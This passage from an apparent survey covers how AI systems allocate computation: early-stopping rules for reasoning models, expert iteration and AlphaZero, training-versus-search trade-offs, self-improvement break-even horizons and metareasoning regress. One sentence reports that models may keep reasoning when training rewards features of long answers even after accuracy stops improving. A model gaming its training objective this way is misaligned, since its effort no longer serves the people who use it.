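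These were small models with short chains of reasoning. Developers now apply similar penalties to much longer chains, and the results depend on where they apply them. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length mattered mainly on questions that a model answered correctly between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. This fits the theory, since extra reasoning has little value when it is unlikely to change whether the answer is right. On these questions, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was near the average length of the correct answers, and fell when it was much shorter or longer. Rewarding length directly could backfire by making models write more or repeat themselves.

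A uniform limit can also cut off useful work. When *StartLux-Decision* (2026) penalised reasoning beyond 512 tokens, the reasoning became about half as long, but accuracy on one test of paired decisions fell to 52.9 per cent. The limit chosen for the released models was 3,072 tokens. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a related trade-off in which training with a fixed budget improves accuracy within that budget but reduces the benefit of a larger one.

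*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) penalized a small model only for answers that exceeded a length budget. Each problem had its own budget, equal to the median length of earlier correct answers, and the penalty was heavier on problems that the model usually solved. This gave the model room to keep trying on difficult ones.

A model can also decide at the start how much to reason. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a model to begin each response by selecting no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. The average response fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, with larger reductions on easier tests. However, a choice made at the start can't use information that appears only during reasoning.

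### Stopping in the middle of reasoning

Other methods decide when to stop as the reasoning proceeds, which is closer to Hay and colleagues' problem. The simplest rule is to stop once the probability that the current answer is right reaches a threshold. *OS-Pruner* (2026) proves that this rule can lose an arbitrarily large amount of value compared with the optimal policy, even with the exact probability and the best possible threshold.

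A threshold on the current probability of being right ignores how much further computation would help. Suppose that two unfinished chains of reasoning each have a 60 per cent chance of giving the right answer. One is about to complete a check that would raise this to 90 per cent, and the other is repeating the same steps. A threshold treats them the same, although only the first should continue. OS-Pruner instead compares the value of stopping with the value of continuing optimally, including a penalty for the extra tokens.

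The price of a token varies between users, so a stopping rule that suits one may not suit another. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) gives an answer a utility of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the price of the tokens used. Its method first learns to predict the results of stopping at each point, which do not depend on the price. It then fits a stopping rule for a particular price, so only the rule needs refitting if the price changes.

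Reasoning models may already contain the information needed to decide when to stop. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, found that this information is implicit in the models, but that the usual way of generating text obscures it. A new sampling method used this information, and training on the results improved both accuracy and efficiency on several difficult mathematics tests.

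*Settle* (2026) trains the model's existing signal for ending its reasoning. During training, the researchers interrupt completed chains of reasoning at successive points and ask for a short answer each time. They then teach the model to stop once its answer has stabilized, rather than when it is first correct. This saves the tokens the model would use to recheck its answer, but a stable answer can still be wrong.

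Early stopping also works for agents that take a series of actions. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) tested it on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With one model, the agent succeeded about as often as with full reasoning and used substantially fewer tokens. With another, it succeeded more often, perhaps because longer reasoning had sometimes led the agent to abandon a good decision.

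Models still have trouble dividing effort between tasks. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding that when several questions share a token budget, reasoning models respond only weakly to how many points each question is worth. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests one reason models keep working on problems that people would abandon. If training happens to reward features of long answers, more reasoning can still score better under the training objective after it has stopped improving accuracy. The paper proposes testing this by assigning reasoning budgets at random, which would separate the effect of extra reasoning from that of problem difficulty.

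Agents with large budgets must also decide what kind of work to do next, such as starting a new attempt, building on an old one or checking a result. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) made this choice an explicit step in an agent. At the main budget settings, the agent did better than agents without this step in every matched comparison, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. It also kept improving with larger budgets, where the others often levelled off. Part of the gain came from using more of the available budget, so someone paying per token would need to subtract the cost of the extra tokens from the benefit.

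## Learning from search so that later decisions need less of it

A good stopping rule saves computation within one decision, but the program still starts the next one from scratch. It can avoid repeating work by learning from its searches. A slow search finds better actions than the program's fast first guesses. The developer trains the program to guess those actions directly, and the next search starts from the improved guesses. Researchers call the rule that produces the fast guesses a policy. It gives each available action a probability, and in the systems below a neural network computes these probabilities.

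### When search improves a policy

Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the expected reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the old policy π afterwards, and let V(*s*) be the expected reward from following π throughout. The policy improvement theorem concerns any new policy π′ that satisfies

Σ π′(*a* | *s*) × Q(*s*, *a*) ≥ V(*s*)

in every situation. Following π′ throughout is then worth at least as much as following π. The proof adds one step at a time. Using π′ for one step and then returning to π loses nothing, by assumption. Using it for a second step loses nothing either, for the same reason, and so on.

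The simplest way to meet the condition is to always take the action with the highest Q. As *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) notes, the guarantee requires the true values of Q for the old policy, while a search usually supplies estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the chosen action can be up to 2ε worse than the old policy's. In a game of 40 decisions where a win is worth 1 and a defeat 0, the total shortfall could reach 0.8 with ε = 0.01. The shortfall is rarely this large, but the theorem no longer rules it out. The theorem also assumes a fixed opponent, while a program that learns by playing itself faces one that keeps changing.

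Training usually moves a network only part of the way towards the policy that the search recommends. This is safe if the search looks one step ahead, but *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that it can make the policy worse if the search looks further. Suppose a player can stop with a score of 0 or begin a two-step plan, which scores 1 if completed and −1 if abandoned halfway. Always following the plan scores 1. Following it with probability 0.25 at each step has an expected score of 0.25 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −0.125, which is worse than never starting.

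*OPTS-TTPO* (2026), which uses tree search to train policies, proves that under strict conditions (a deterministic environment and an exact value function), extending a search never lowers the objective it maximises. Its search takes the best value among the branches, which avoids the averaging that can make UCT pathological.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, turned this idea into a training method called expert iteration. The "apprentice" is a fast neural network and the "expert" is a slow tree search. Each round has four steps:

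1. The apprentice plays games against itself to generate positions.
2. The expert searches each position and recommends a move.
3. The developer trains the apprentice to predict the expert's recommendations.
4. The expert starts using the new apprentice to guide its search.

They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. The first expert was ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. One apprentice learned to predict the move the expert chose, and another learned to predict the share of simulations the expert gave each move. Both failed to predict the expert's move in about 47 per cent of positions, but the second was 50 Elo points stronger. The shares show when two moves are nearly equal, so training on them penalises the apprentice less for choosing the slightly worse one.

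After further training, the second apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so a single pass through the network was at least as strong as 10,000 simulations.

Anthony and colleagues then used the network to guide the search by adding a bonus to each move's UCT score. The bonus is 100 times the network's probability for the move, divided by one more than the number of times the search has tried it. For a move with probability 0.3, the bonus starts at 30 and falls to 0.3 after 99 trials. The network therefore influences the search most at the start, and the simulation results gradually come to matter more.

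Search guided by the network won 97 per cent of games against plain search, a lead of about 600 Elo points. The network made each simulation take twice as long, but plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56 per cent of games against the original plain search, a lead of about 40 points. Later apprentices, without using search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final program won 59.3 per cent of games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had dominated computer Hex, even though MoHex used ten times as many iterations.

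### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program began with random play and no information about Go beyond the rules. One network takes a position and returns a probability *p*(*a*) for each move and an estimate *v* of who will win.

For each move of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. It uses *p* to decide which moves to examine and *v* to evaluate new positions, with no random playouts. It stores the position, the search's move probabilities π(*a*) and the eventual result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

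(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term of the loss trains the network to predict the winner, the second trains it to match the search's move probabilities, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it with and without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for AlphaZero, a more general successor, and for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. The table gives Elo ratings, which are not comparable between Go and chess.

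| Program | Move probabilities alone | Position evaluation alone | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3,055 | – | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The middle column is a one-step search, in which the program evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the move that leads to the best one. In chess this takes about 30 evaluations. The one-step search gained AlphaZero 215 points, and 400 simulations gained it another 478.

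Without search, AlphaGo Zero was rated only 89 Elo points below the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the European champion in 2015. So its network had learned much of what search provides, but adding search still raised its rating by 2,130 points. Learning also makes each search more efficient. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a chess match while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

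Search may be more valuable in training than in use. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* tested MuZero, a version of AlphaZero that also learns the rules, in board games, video games and simulated robots. Search helped most by supplying targets and experience for learning, and less by choosing the final actions.

### Improvement with few simulations

AlphaZero's designers found its search rule largely by trial and error. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. The share of simulations that each move receives approaches the probabilities *y* that maximise

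Σ *y*(*a*) × *q*(*a*) − λ × KL(*p*, *y*).

Here *q*(*a*) is the search's estimate of a move's value, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *y* departs from the network's probabilities *p*. The search therefore looks for valuable moves but pays a penalty for disagreeing with the network. The penalty's weight is

λ = *c*√*N* / (*A* + *N*),

where *N* is the number of simulations, *A* is the number of moves and *c* is a constant. For large *N*, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*N*.

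For example, suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the search estimates their values as 0.5 and 0.6. With *c* = 1, the solution gives the second move a probability of about 0.45 after 100 simulations and 0.92 after 10,000, because the search values count for more relative to the network's probabilities as the number of simulations grows.

The simulation shares can be far from this solution when there are few simulations. If the solution stays fixed during the search, the error for any move is at most (*A* − 1)/(*A* + *N*). In Go, with 362 possible moves, this limit is 0.18 after 1,600 simulations but 0.96 after 16, close to the maximum possible error of 1. A move that the search never tries can't receive any credit, and a good move discovered late may get too few simulations to affect training. Grill and colleagues computed the exact solution instead of using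 the shares, and their version performed consistently across simulation budgets.

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case in which a small search makes the policy worse. Three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A program that can examine only two moves, and examines the two most probable, always gets 0.

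Their remedy is to add a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each move's probability and examine the moves with the highest totals. Picking the move with the highest total is equivalent to drawing a move at random from the policy. After the search, the program adds a bonus to each examined move's total, larger for moves with higher values, and plays the move with the highest new total. The bonus can replace the original draw only with a move that is at least as good, so on average the choice is never worse than the policy's. In the example, the program examines the winning move 49 per cent of the time, so with a large enough bonus its choice is worth 0.49 on average.

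This proof also assumes that the search evaluates moves correctly. In practice the values are estimates, but on a 9 × 9 Go board the Gumbel version still learned reliably with two simulations a move, while MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer. On the full board, with 400 simulations a move, the Gumbel version matched or exceeded MuZero.

### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. All of them searched 64 nodes in training, and Jones then varied that number in play. A tenfold increase in training computation raised an agent's strength by about 500 Elo points, and *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that this rate was the same for every board size.

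Training and search could also substitute for each other. At a given strength, each tenfold increase in training computation replaced about a fifteenfold increase in search, until the search was down to one node. Dividing the search by *k* therefore requires multiplying the training by about

10^(log *k* / log 15) = *k*^0.85.

Halving the search takes 1.8 times as much training. Replacing a 64-node search with a single node takes about 34 times as much.

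Suppose an agent needs to search 960 nodes per move to play well enough but has time for only 64. Ten times as much training would cut the number it needs by a factor of 15, to 64. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives a figure of about 4.12 million operations per node for one of Jones's networks. If the network stays the same size, the computation per move falls from about 4 billion operations to 264 million. If the original training took 10¹⁵ operations, the savings would equal the additional 9 × 10¹⁵ after about 2.4 million moves.

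The rate was measured on small Hex boards, so an engineer working on another task should measure it again. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar relationships between computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but warns that they may not hold for Go, chess and shogi. If they do hold, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger in the same training time with networks up to 100 times larger. But such networks would have taken longer to evaluate each position, which matters when moves have a time limit.

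### Self-AIXI

In theory, learning can replace planning almost entirely. AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment, chooses its next action by working out the best continuation of each possible action. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an alternative, Self-AIXI, which optimises only its next action and predicts its later ones from its past behaviour.

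Self-AIXI uses a weighted average ξ of possible environments and a weighted average ζ of possible policies. After each step, it gives more weight to the environments that predicted what it observed and to the policies that predicted what it did. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that the environment is ξ and that it will follow ζ afterwards. This action is at least as good as the average action under ζ. As ζ learns to predict these actions, the agent has a better policy to improve on. This resembles expert iteration with a one-step search.

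Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and the best possible value under ξ tends to zero. Self-AIXI therefore eventually does as well as AIXI. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and neither agent is computable. In small experiments with computable approximations of both agents, the approximation of Self-AIXI did better than that of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

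One assumption is that the policies in ζ include Self-AIXI's own. This is hard to arrange because the agent's policy depends on its prior probabilities. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes, changing the prior changes the policy that the prior has to include. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) solves this problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

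The other assumption limits how much worse the agent can do by taking an action it would not normally take. After the worst next action, its expected shortfall from the optimum must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after its usual action, where γ is its discount factor for future rewards. When γ is 0.9, the shortfall can be at most about 11 per cent larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases, but the 2025 paper notes that nobody has proved it for any combination of policies and environments, so the convergence result is still conditional.

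### Inherited errors and unfamiliar situations

A network that learns from a search also learns the search's mistakes. For example, a network trained on the moves of the program that gave up pawns to delay losing a knight would learn to do the same, and a search guided by that network might spend less time on other moves.

AlphaGo Zero had some protection against this. It learned its evaluations from the actual results of games, and random noise at the root gave neglected moves a chance of being searched. Silver and colleagues also replaced the network only when a new one beat it. But Danihelka and colleagues point out that the noise can make a good policy worse.

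The quality of the teacher matters more than how closely the student copies it. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network on the moves of human experts to compare with AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own search. The network trained on human moves predicted them better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

A network trained to imitate a fixed search program may remain weaker than the program, even if the network is large. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to evaluate 15.3 billion chess moves and trained networks to predict the evaluations. Producing the evaluations took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,299 without search, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish. A network half that size reached 2,259, so a still larger network might close the gap only slowly.

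An average rating can also hide failures in difficult positions. AlphaZero solved 95.6 per cent of a set of chess puzzles with search, but only 56.1 per cent using its move probabilities alone. Each puzzle requires an exact sequence of moves, so a policy that usually picks a reasonable move often fails. The student of Stockfish solved 95.4 per cent, but it still failed far more often than Stockfish, which solved 99.8 per cent. The student's input was only the current position, without the earlier moves, so it needed a separate fix to recognise draws by repetition.

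Imitation is least reliable in situations that the training data did not cover. A network trained only on positions that the expert reached is not trained on the positions that its own mistakes lead to. Anthony and colleagues therefore had the expert analyse positions from the network's own games. This made the network 120 Elo points stronger, but it also quadrupled the training data, so not all of the gain came from the choice of positions. Another safeguard is to keep some search for unfamiliar or critical situations, since search can examine the actual consequences of a move.

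### Distilling reasoning into language models

Developers use the same approach with language models. The expert is a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts, and the apprentice learns from its successes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two versions. In rejection sampling, a model generates many chains of reasoning, and the developer trains it on those that reach the right answer. In long-to-short distillation, a smaller or faster model learns from good solutions by a stronger model that reasons for longer. De Sabbata and colleagues similarly train a model on its better-scoring chains, but their score includes a penalty for length.

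Rejection sampling requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. An answer checker does this, as the game's result does in AlphaGo Zero, but it may accept a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

A model can also learn to carry out the search itself. In *TSLM*, Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) trained language models on complete search trees, including the branches that failed. Special markers show where the tree branches, so the model can explore several paths in one response without recomputing the part they share. At inference time, this was more efficient than an external search, which has to call the model separately for each branch.

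Not every search transfers this easily. Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, wrote programs to solve nine kinds of puzzle and trained a 30-billion-parameter language model on their steps, written out as reasoning. The model solved at least 99 per cent of the puzzles in each of four kinds that needed only lookup or direct calculation. The hardest kind was a set of equations in which symbols stood for unknown digits and operations. Patel's program solved 71 per cent of these by trying possibilities and backtracking, but the model solved only 1 to 7 per cent across eleven ways of writing out the search.

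The model had learned to produce text that looked like a search. Its arithmetic was right on 97 to 100 per cent of lines, but its decisions to keep or reject a possibility were right only 16 to 57 per cent of the time. In one case, it calculated that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the digit it needed, and then wrote on the same line that nothing matched.

When Patel gave the model the key to the symbols, so it could calculate the answer directly, its accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3 to 57 per cent. Giving it half the key barely helped. This is good evidence that the search caused most of the difficulty. Three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, did no better on the original puzzles. The result may not hold for much larger models, or for full training, since Patel trained only small add-on adapters.

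Two other approaches worked better. On a puzzle about strings of eight bits, training the model on searches it had already carried out successfully raised its accuracy from 53 to 68 per cent, while training on explanations that skipped the search left accuracy at about 5 per cent. The winner of the competition that supplied the puzzles avoided most of the search. For the symbol puzzles, the winning model memorised a catalogue of 4,205 entries listing possible solutions, then checked the candidates as it reasoned. It scored 92 per cent on the competition's hidden test, compared with 86 per cent for Patel's best entry.

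## Dividing effort between acting now and improving the procedure

Training a network takes time and computation before it brings any benefit, and so does almost every other way of improving a procedure. The agent could use that time and computation to act instead. How much it gains from the improvement depends on how long it will use the improved procedure.

### The break-even horizon

Suppose that an agent has *T* steps left and produces one unit of utility in each step that it acts. It can stop acting for *K* steps to find an improvement that raises its yield per step by a fraction *g*. Carrying on as before is worth *T*, and improving first is worth (*T* − *K*)(1 + *g*). Improving is therefore better when

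*T* > *K*(1 + *g*) / *g*.

The right-hand side is the break-even horizon. If the search takes 100 steps and raises the yield by 10 per cent, the horizon is 1,100 steps, with 100 to find the improvement and 1,000 to recover the 100 units lost during the search at an extra 0.1 a step. A similar calculation gave the earlier estimate that extra training for a Hex program breaks even after about 2.4 million moves.

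The formula also limits how much time the agent should spend on an improvement. For a gain of *g*, it should spend less than a fraction *g*/(1 + *g*) of its remaining time, which is about 9 per cent for a gain of 10 per cent and 50 per cent for a gain of 100 per cent.

An attempt may also fail. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the expected gain is *pg*, which replaces *g* in the formula. With an even chance of success, the horizon in the example rises from 1,100 to 2,100 steps. If the agent can recognise a failing attempt halfway through and give up, the horizon falls to 1,600.

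Some agents can't afford to stop acting altogether. An agent that spends only a fraction *f* of each step on the search takes *K*/*f* steps to finish it, and its break-even horizon is

*K*/*g* + *K*/*f*.

If the agent in the example spends a tenth of its time on the search, it needs 2,000 steps to break even, because the improvement arrives 900 steps later. Unless something prevents it, the agent should do the search all at once and as early as possible.

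### Discounting

An agent may value later steps less than earlier ones. A discount factor γ of 0.999 makes each step worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before. The same factor can stand for a 0.1 per cent chance at each step that the procedure goes out of use, so its expected life is 1,000 steps.

With no end date, acting at once is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Improving first multiplies this by γ^*K*(1 + *g*), so it pays only if

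*g* > γ^(−*K*) − 1.

For a search of 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.999, *g* must exceed about 10.5 per cent. An improvement of 10 per cent, which made up for the steps spent searching after 1,100 steps without discounting, now never does. The table gives the break-even horizon for a search of 100 steps when there is also an end date.

| Gain in yield | No discounting | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999 |
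|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2,100 | 2,344 | never |
| 10 per cent | 1,100 | 1,159 | never |
| 20 per cent | 600 | 616 | 846 |
| 50 per cent | 300 | 303 | 336 |

Discounting hardly matters for large improvements, because they make up for the effort spent on them before it has much effect. It rules out small improvements altogether, so an engineer considering one needs a fairly good idea of how soon the procedure will be replaced.

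### One improvement after another

The same rule leads to strange results if an agent can repeat the investment on the same terms. If the agent has 10,000 steps left and each 100-step improvement raises its yield by 10 per cent, then by the rule it should make 89 improvements and act only in the last 1,100 steps, at about 4,800 times its original yield. If there is no end date, the discount factor is 0.999 per step and each 100-step improvement raises the yield by 20 per cent, then every improvement multiplies the value of the future by 1.2 × 0.905 = 1.086. Improving again is always better than acting, so an agent that follows the rule never acts.

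In practice, improvements usually get harder to find. If each gain in the last example is 80 per cent of the one before, the fourth is 10.2 per cent, below the threshold of 10.5, so the agent starts work after three improvements. The decision therefore depends heavily on how quickly the gains shrink, which is hard to know in advance.

Published figures for *g* are rare. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) calculates some from the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code and tests determine which versions survive. On a benchmark of real software problems, the average edit in the main run raised the share of problems solved by 1.1 percentage points. A typical edit fixed about 7 problems out of 58 and broke about 6. The average was −0.7 points in a run where the original agent did all the editing, and +0.1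 in a run where each working version replaced the last. With 39 edits and a standard deviation of 7.2 points, even the 1.1-point average is within one standard error of zero.

The system still improved a great deal, because it could discard its failures. The main run went from solving 20 per cent of problems to 50 per cent, while the run that kept every working version never got above 23.3 per cent. If each run made 80 attempts, and each attempt took as much computation as solving 60 problems, the break-even horizon would be about 8,000 problems for the main run and 34,000 for the other. These figures are rough because they leave out the work of writing the edits and use the best of many noisy scores. But He also simulated the main run with edits that had no effect on average, and selection alone produced a typical best score of 51 per cent.

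### Planning and execution

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, study a similar trade-off within a single task. They divide the total time *t* into three parts,

*t* = *t*_e + *t*_m + *t*_mm.

Here *t*_e is the time spent executing a solution, *t*_m is the time spent on metareasoning about how to solve the problem, and *t*_mm is the time spent deciding how to divide time between execution and metareasoning. More metareasoning can make the execution faster or better, but it also takes time.

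Suppose that a job takes 100 minutes without planning, and that planning for *m* minutes cuts this to 100/(1 + *m*/4). The total time is lowest with 16 minutes of planning and 20 of execution. Beyond that, another minute of planning would save just under a minute of execution. For a job that takes 400 minutes without planning, the best division is 36 minutes of planning and 40 of execution, so a job four times as long should get a little over twice as much planning.

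Now suppose the agent always plans for 10 minutes. The shorter job takes 38.6 minutes instead of the 36 it would take with the ideal division, so working out that division is worthwhile only if it takes less than 2.6 minutes. The longer job takes 124 minutes instead of 76, so the calculation is worthwhile if it takes less than 48 minutes. Horvitz and Breese also consider planning ability as a lasting asset, worth more the longer the agent will use it.

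A companion paper, *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (2013; first presented in 1990), tested the idea on belief networks, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another. Before calculating any probabilities, a program can search for a better way of grouping the facts. At each point it compares the value of searching further with the value of solving the network using the best grouping found so far. The benefit of optimising this choice depended on how quickly an answer lost value with delay.

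### Learning what extra resources are worth

These calculations need a value for *g*, and an agent can't find it by simulating its improved self, because that would take resources it doesn't yet have. Hibbard (2014) points out in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that the environment will keep changing while the agent slowly works through what it would compute with a faster machine.

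Hibbard's agent learns from its own history instead. At time *t*, it gives the action it took at an earlier time *i* the value

Σ γ^(*j*−*i*) *u*_*j* / (1 − γ^(*t*−*i*+1)), with the sum from *j* = *i* to *t*,

where *u*_*j* is the utility it received at time *j*. The division scales the result up to what an endless future would be worth if it continued in the same way. The agent adds these values to its record of observations and looks for the program that best explains the whole record, with a preference for shorter programs. That program models the agent as well as its environment. The agent uses it to predict the value of each possible next action, including actions that would give it more memory or speed, and takes the one with the highest prediction.

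Results from chess suggest that such predictions are possible. Hibbard cites Diogo Ferreira, who found an approximate relation between a chess program's search depth and its Elo rating. A programmer can use this relation to estimate how well a deeper-searching program will play before building it.

The method has a bias against recent investments. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that gets a utility of 0.5 at every step gives its past actions a value of 5. Suppose an upgrade yields a utility of 0 for one step and 1 at every step afterwards. Its value is 4.7 after two steps, 6.3 after three and close to 9 in the long run, so it briefly looks worse than the past actions. The agent also has to extrapolate if it has never tried a similar upgrade. Finding the best program takes computation that grows exponentially with the length of the record, so in practice the agent has to approximate.

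### The regress

Deciding how much to invest in improvement also takes effort, and the agent's procedure for deciding may itself be poor. An agent could stop work to look for a faster algorithm, then stop that to improve how it looks for algorithms, and so on. Each pause might seem worthwhile, but the agent would get nothing done, and in a dangerous environment it might be killed before it acts. Wherever it stops adding levels, it relies on an outermost method it has never checked. A company may review its projects and even how it runs the reviews, but at some point it relies on a habit that nobody has compared with alternatives.

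People do stop, and the philosopher Hanti Lin (2014) defines the regress problem as explaining what makes it rational to do so.

In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin calls a regress, or endless series of questions, harmless if every level beyond some point leads back to the same decision, and vicious if it never settles. He uses a simple model to show that optimising can lead to a vicious regress. He had also written about the problem with Bernard Walliser in 1988.

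In one example, a firm's most profitable output depends on the wage, and the firm pays programmers that same wage to calculate that output. Once the firm subtracts their pay, a cruder calculation may be more profitable. But choosing between calculations takes more programming, and the firm has not yet counted the pay for that. Each further calculation can include the cost of the one before it, but not its own.

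Mongin then assumes that a rule costs more if it contains more distinct decisions. A rule that gives a different output for every wage therefore costs more than the rule "always produce 500 units". If 500 units is best at today's wage, the fixed rule gives the same output at a lower cost. But the firm now needs a higher-level rule to match fixed rules to wages. That rule also contains many decisions, so at the next level a fixed rule replaces it too, and so on. The series never settles unless the best output is the same at every wage.

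This result is less damaging than it sounds, because if all fixed rules cost the same, the firm makes 500 units at every level and only the rule it follows keeps changing. Mongin acknowledges that the regress would be quite different if the wage did not affect costs at every level, and describes the result as an argument that optimising is sometimes irrational rather than an impossibility theorem.

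In *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, Lipman (1991) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Suppose an agent must choose between $100 and a bet that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent can read the number but doesn't know whether it is prime, so it treats both answers as possible, although one is logically impossible.

The agent's options start with these two actions. Lipman adds every way of computing something before choosing between them. The agent may be unsure how well those computations would work, so Lipman also adds ways of finding out, such as buying a book of algorithms, and then ways of choosing among those. Lipman asks whether this process ever produces a complete set, one that already includes every way of resolving the agent's doubts about its options.

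The finite levels are generally not enough. A procedure could use a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on without end, so that it belongs to no finite level. Lipman therefore continues the construction with infinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers, and proves that it eventually reaches a complete set. The finite levels are enough if every computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels, and if the number of steps is limited. A real computer working to a deadline plausibly meets these conditions.

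An economist goes through these levels to describe the agent's situation, while the agent itself only takes whichever option it believes to be best. The proof holds even if that belief is badly wrong. Mongin's series fails to settle because each level includes a cost that the level below left out, whereas Lipman's complete set already contains every way of refining the choice. Lipman's result therefore shows that an economist can consistently assume that a person with limited rationality chooses the "optimal" procedure. It gives an engineer little help, because the proof does not show how to construct the complete set and takes the agent's beliefs about its options as given.

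The regress also appears in practical planning. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover deciding what to do as a sandstorm approaches. They combine the state of the world and the state of the planning program into one decision problem, in which the rover either acts on its current plan or lets the program run for another step. They prove that this problem is at most polynomially harder to solve than the original planning problem, meaning that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the planning time.

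That is still too much computation for a rover with little time. The extra work needs its own time budget, which restarts the regress, and setting up the combined problem may require running the planning program to the end, when there would be nothing left to decide. Lin and colleagues therefore use a myopic rule, reapplied at every step. In their experiments it did very well on problems where metareasoning could help a lot.

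### Information-theoretic bounded rationality

Ortega, Braun and colleagues reject the extra levels altogether. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), they object that metareasoning only restates perfect optimisation. The agent still has to find the exact maximum of a new objective, the utility minus a penalty for computation, and this is usually harder than solving the original problem.

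Their alternative starts with a probability distribution *Q* over the options, which represents what the agent would choose without deliberating. Deliberation changes it to a distribution *P*, which maximises

Σ *P*(*x*)*U*(*x*) − (1/α) Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures, in units of information, how far the agent has moved from its first guess, *Q*, and 1/α is the weight on each unit. When α is close to zero, this weight is very large and the agent keeps to *Q*. When α is large, the agent nearly always picks the best option. In between, the solution makes *P*(*x*) proportional to *Q*(*x*)e^(α*U*(*x*)). The objective closely resembles the one that AlphaZero's search approximately maximises, with the network's move probabilities in place of *Q*.

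An agent can follow this solution without calculating it. It draws an option at random from *Q* and accepts it with probability e^(α(*U*(*x*) − *U*\*)), where *U*\* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws another. The agent never has to compare all the options. This is a version of what Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough.

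Suppose that 1 per cent of a very large set of options are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. If α is 2, the agent makes about 7 draws on average and has a 7 per cent chance of choosing a good option. If α is 5, it makes 60 draws and has a 60 per cent chance. If α is 10, it makes almost 100 draws and has a 99.6 per cent chance, so raising α further barely helps. These figures are the same for a million options as for a billion. Ortega and colleagues ran a simulation with a million options whose utilities varied more smoothly, and found that the gains shrank steadily as the agent searched more.

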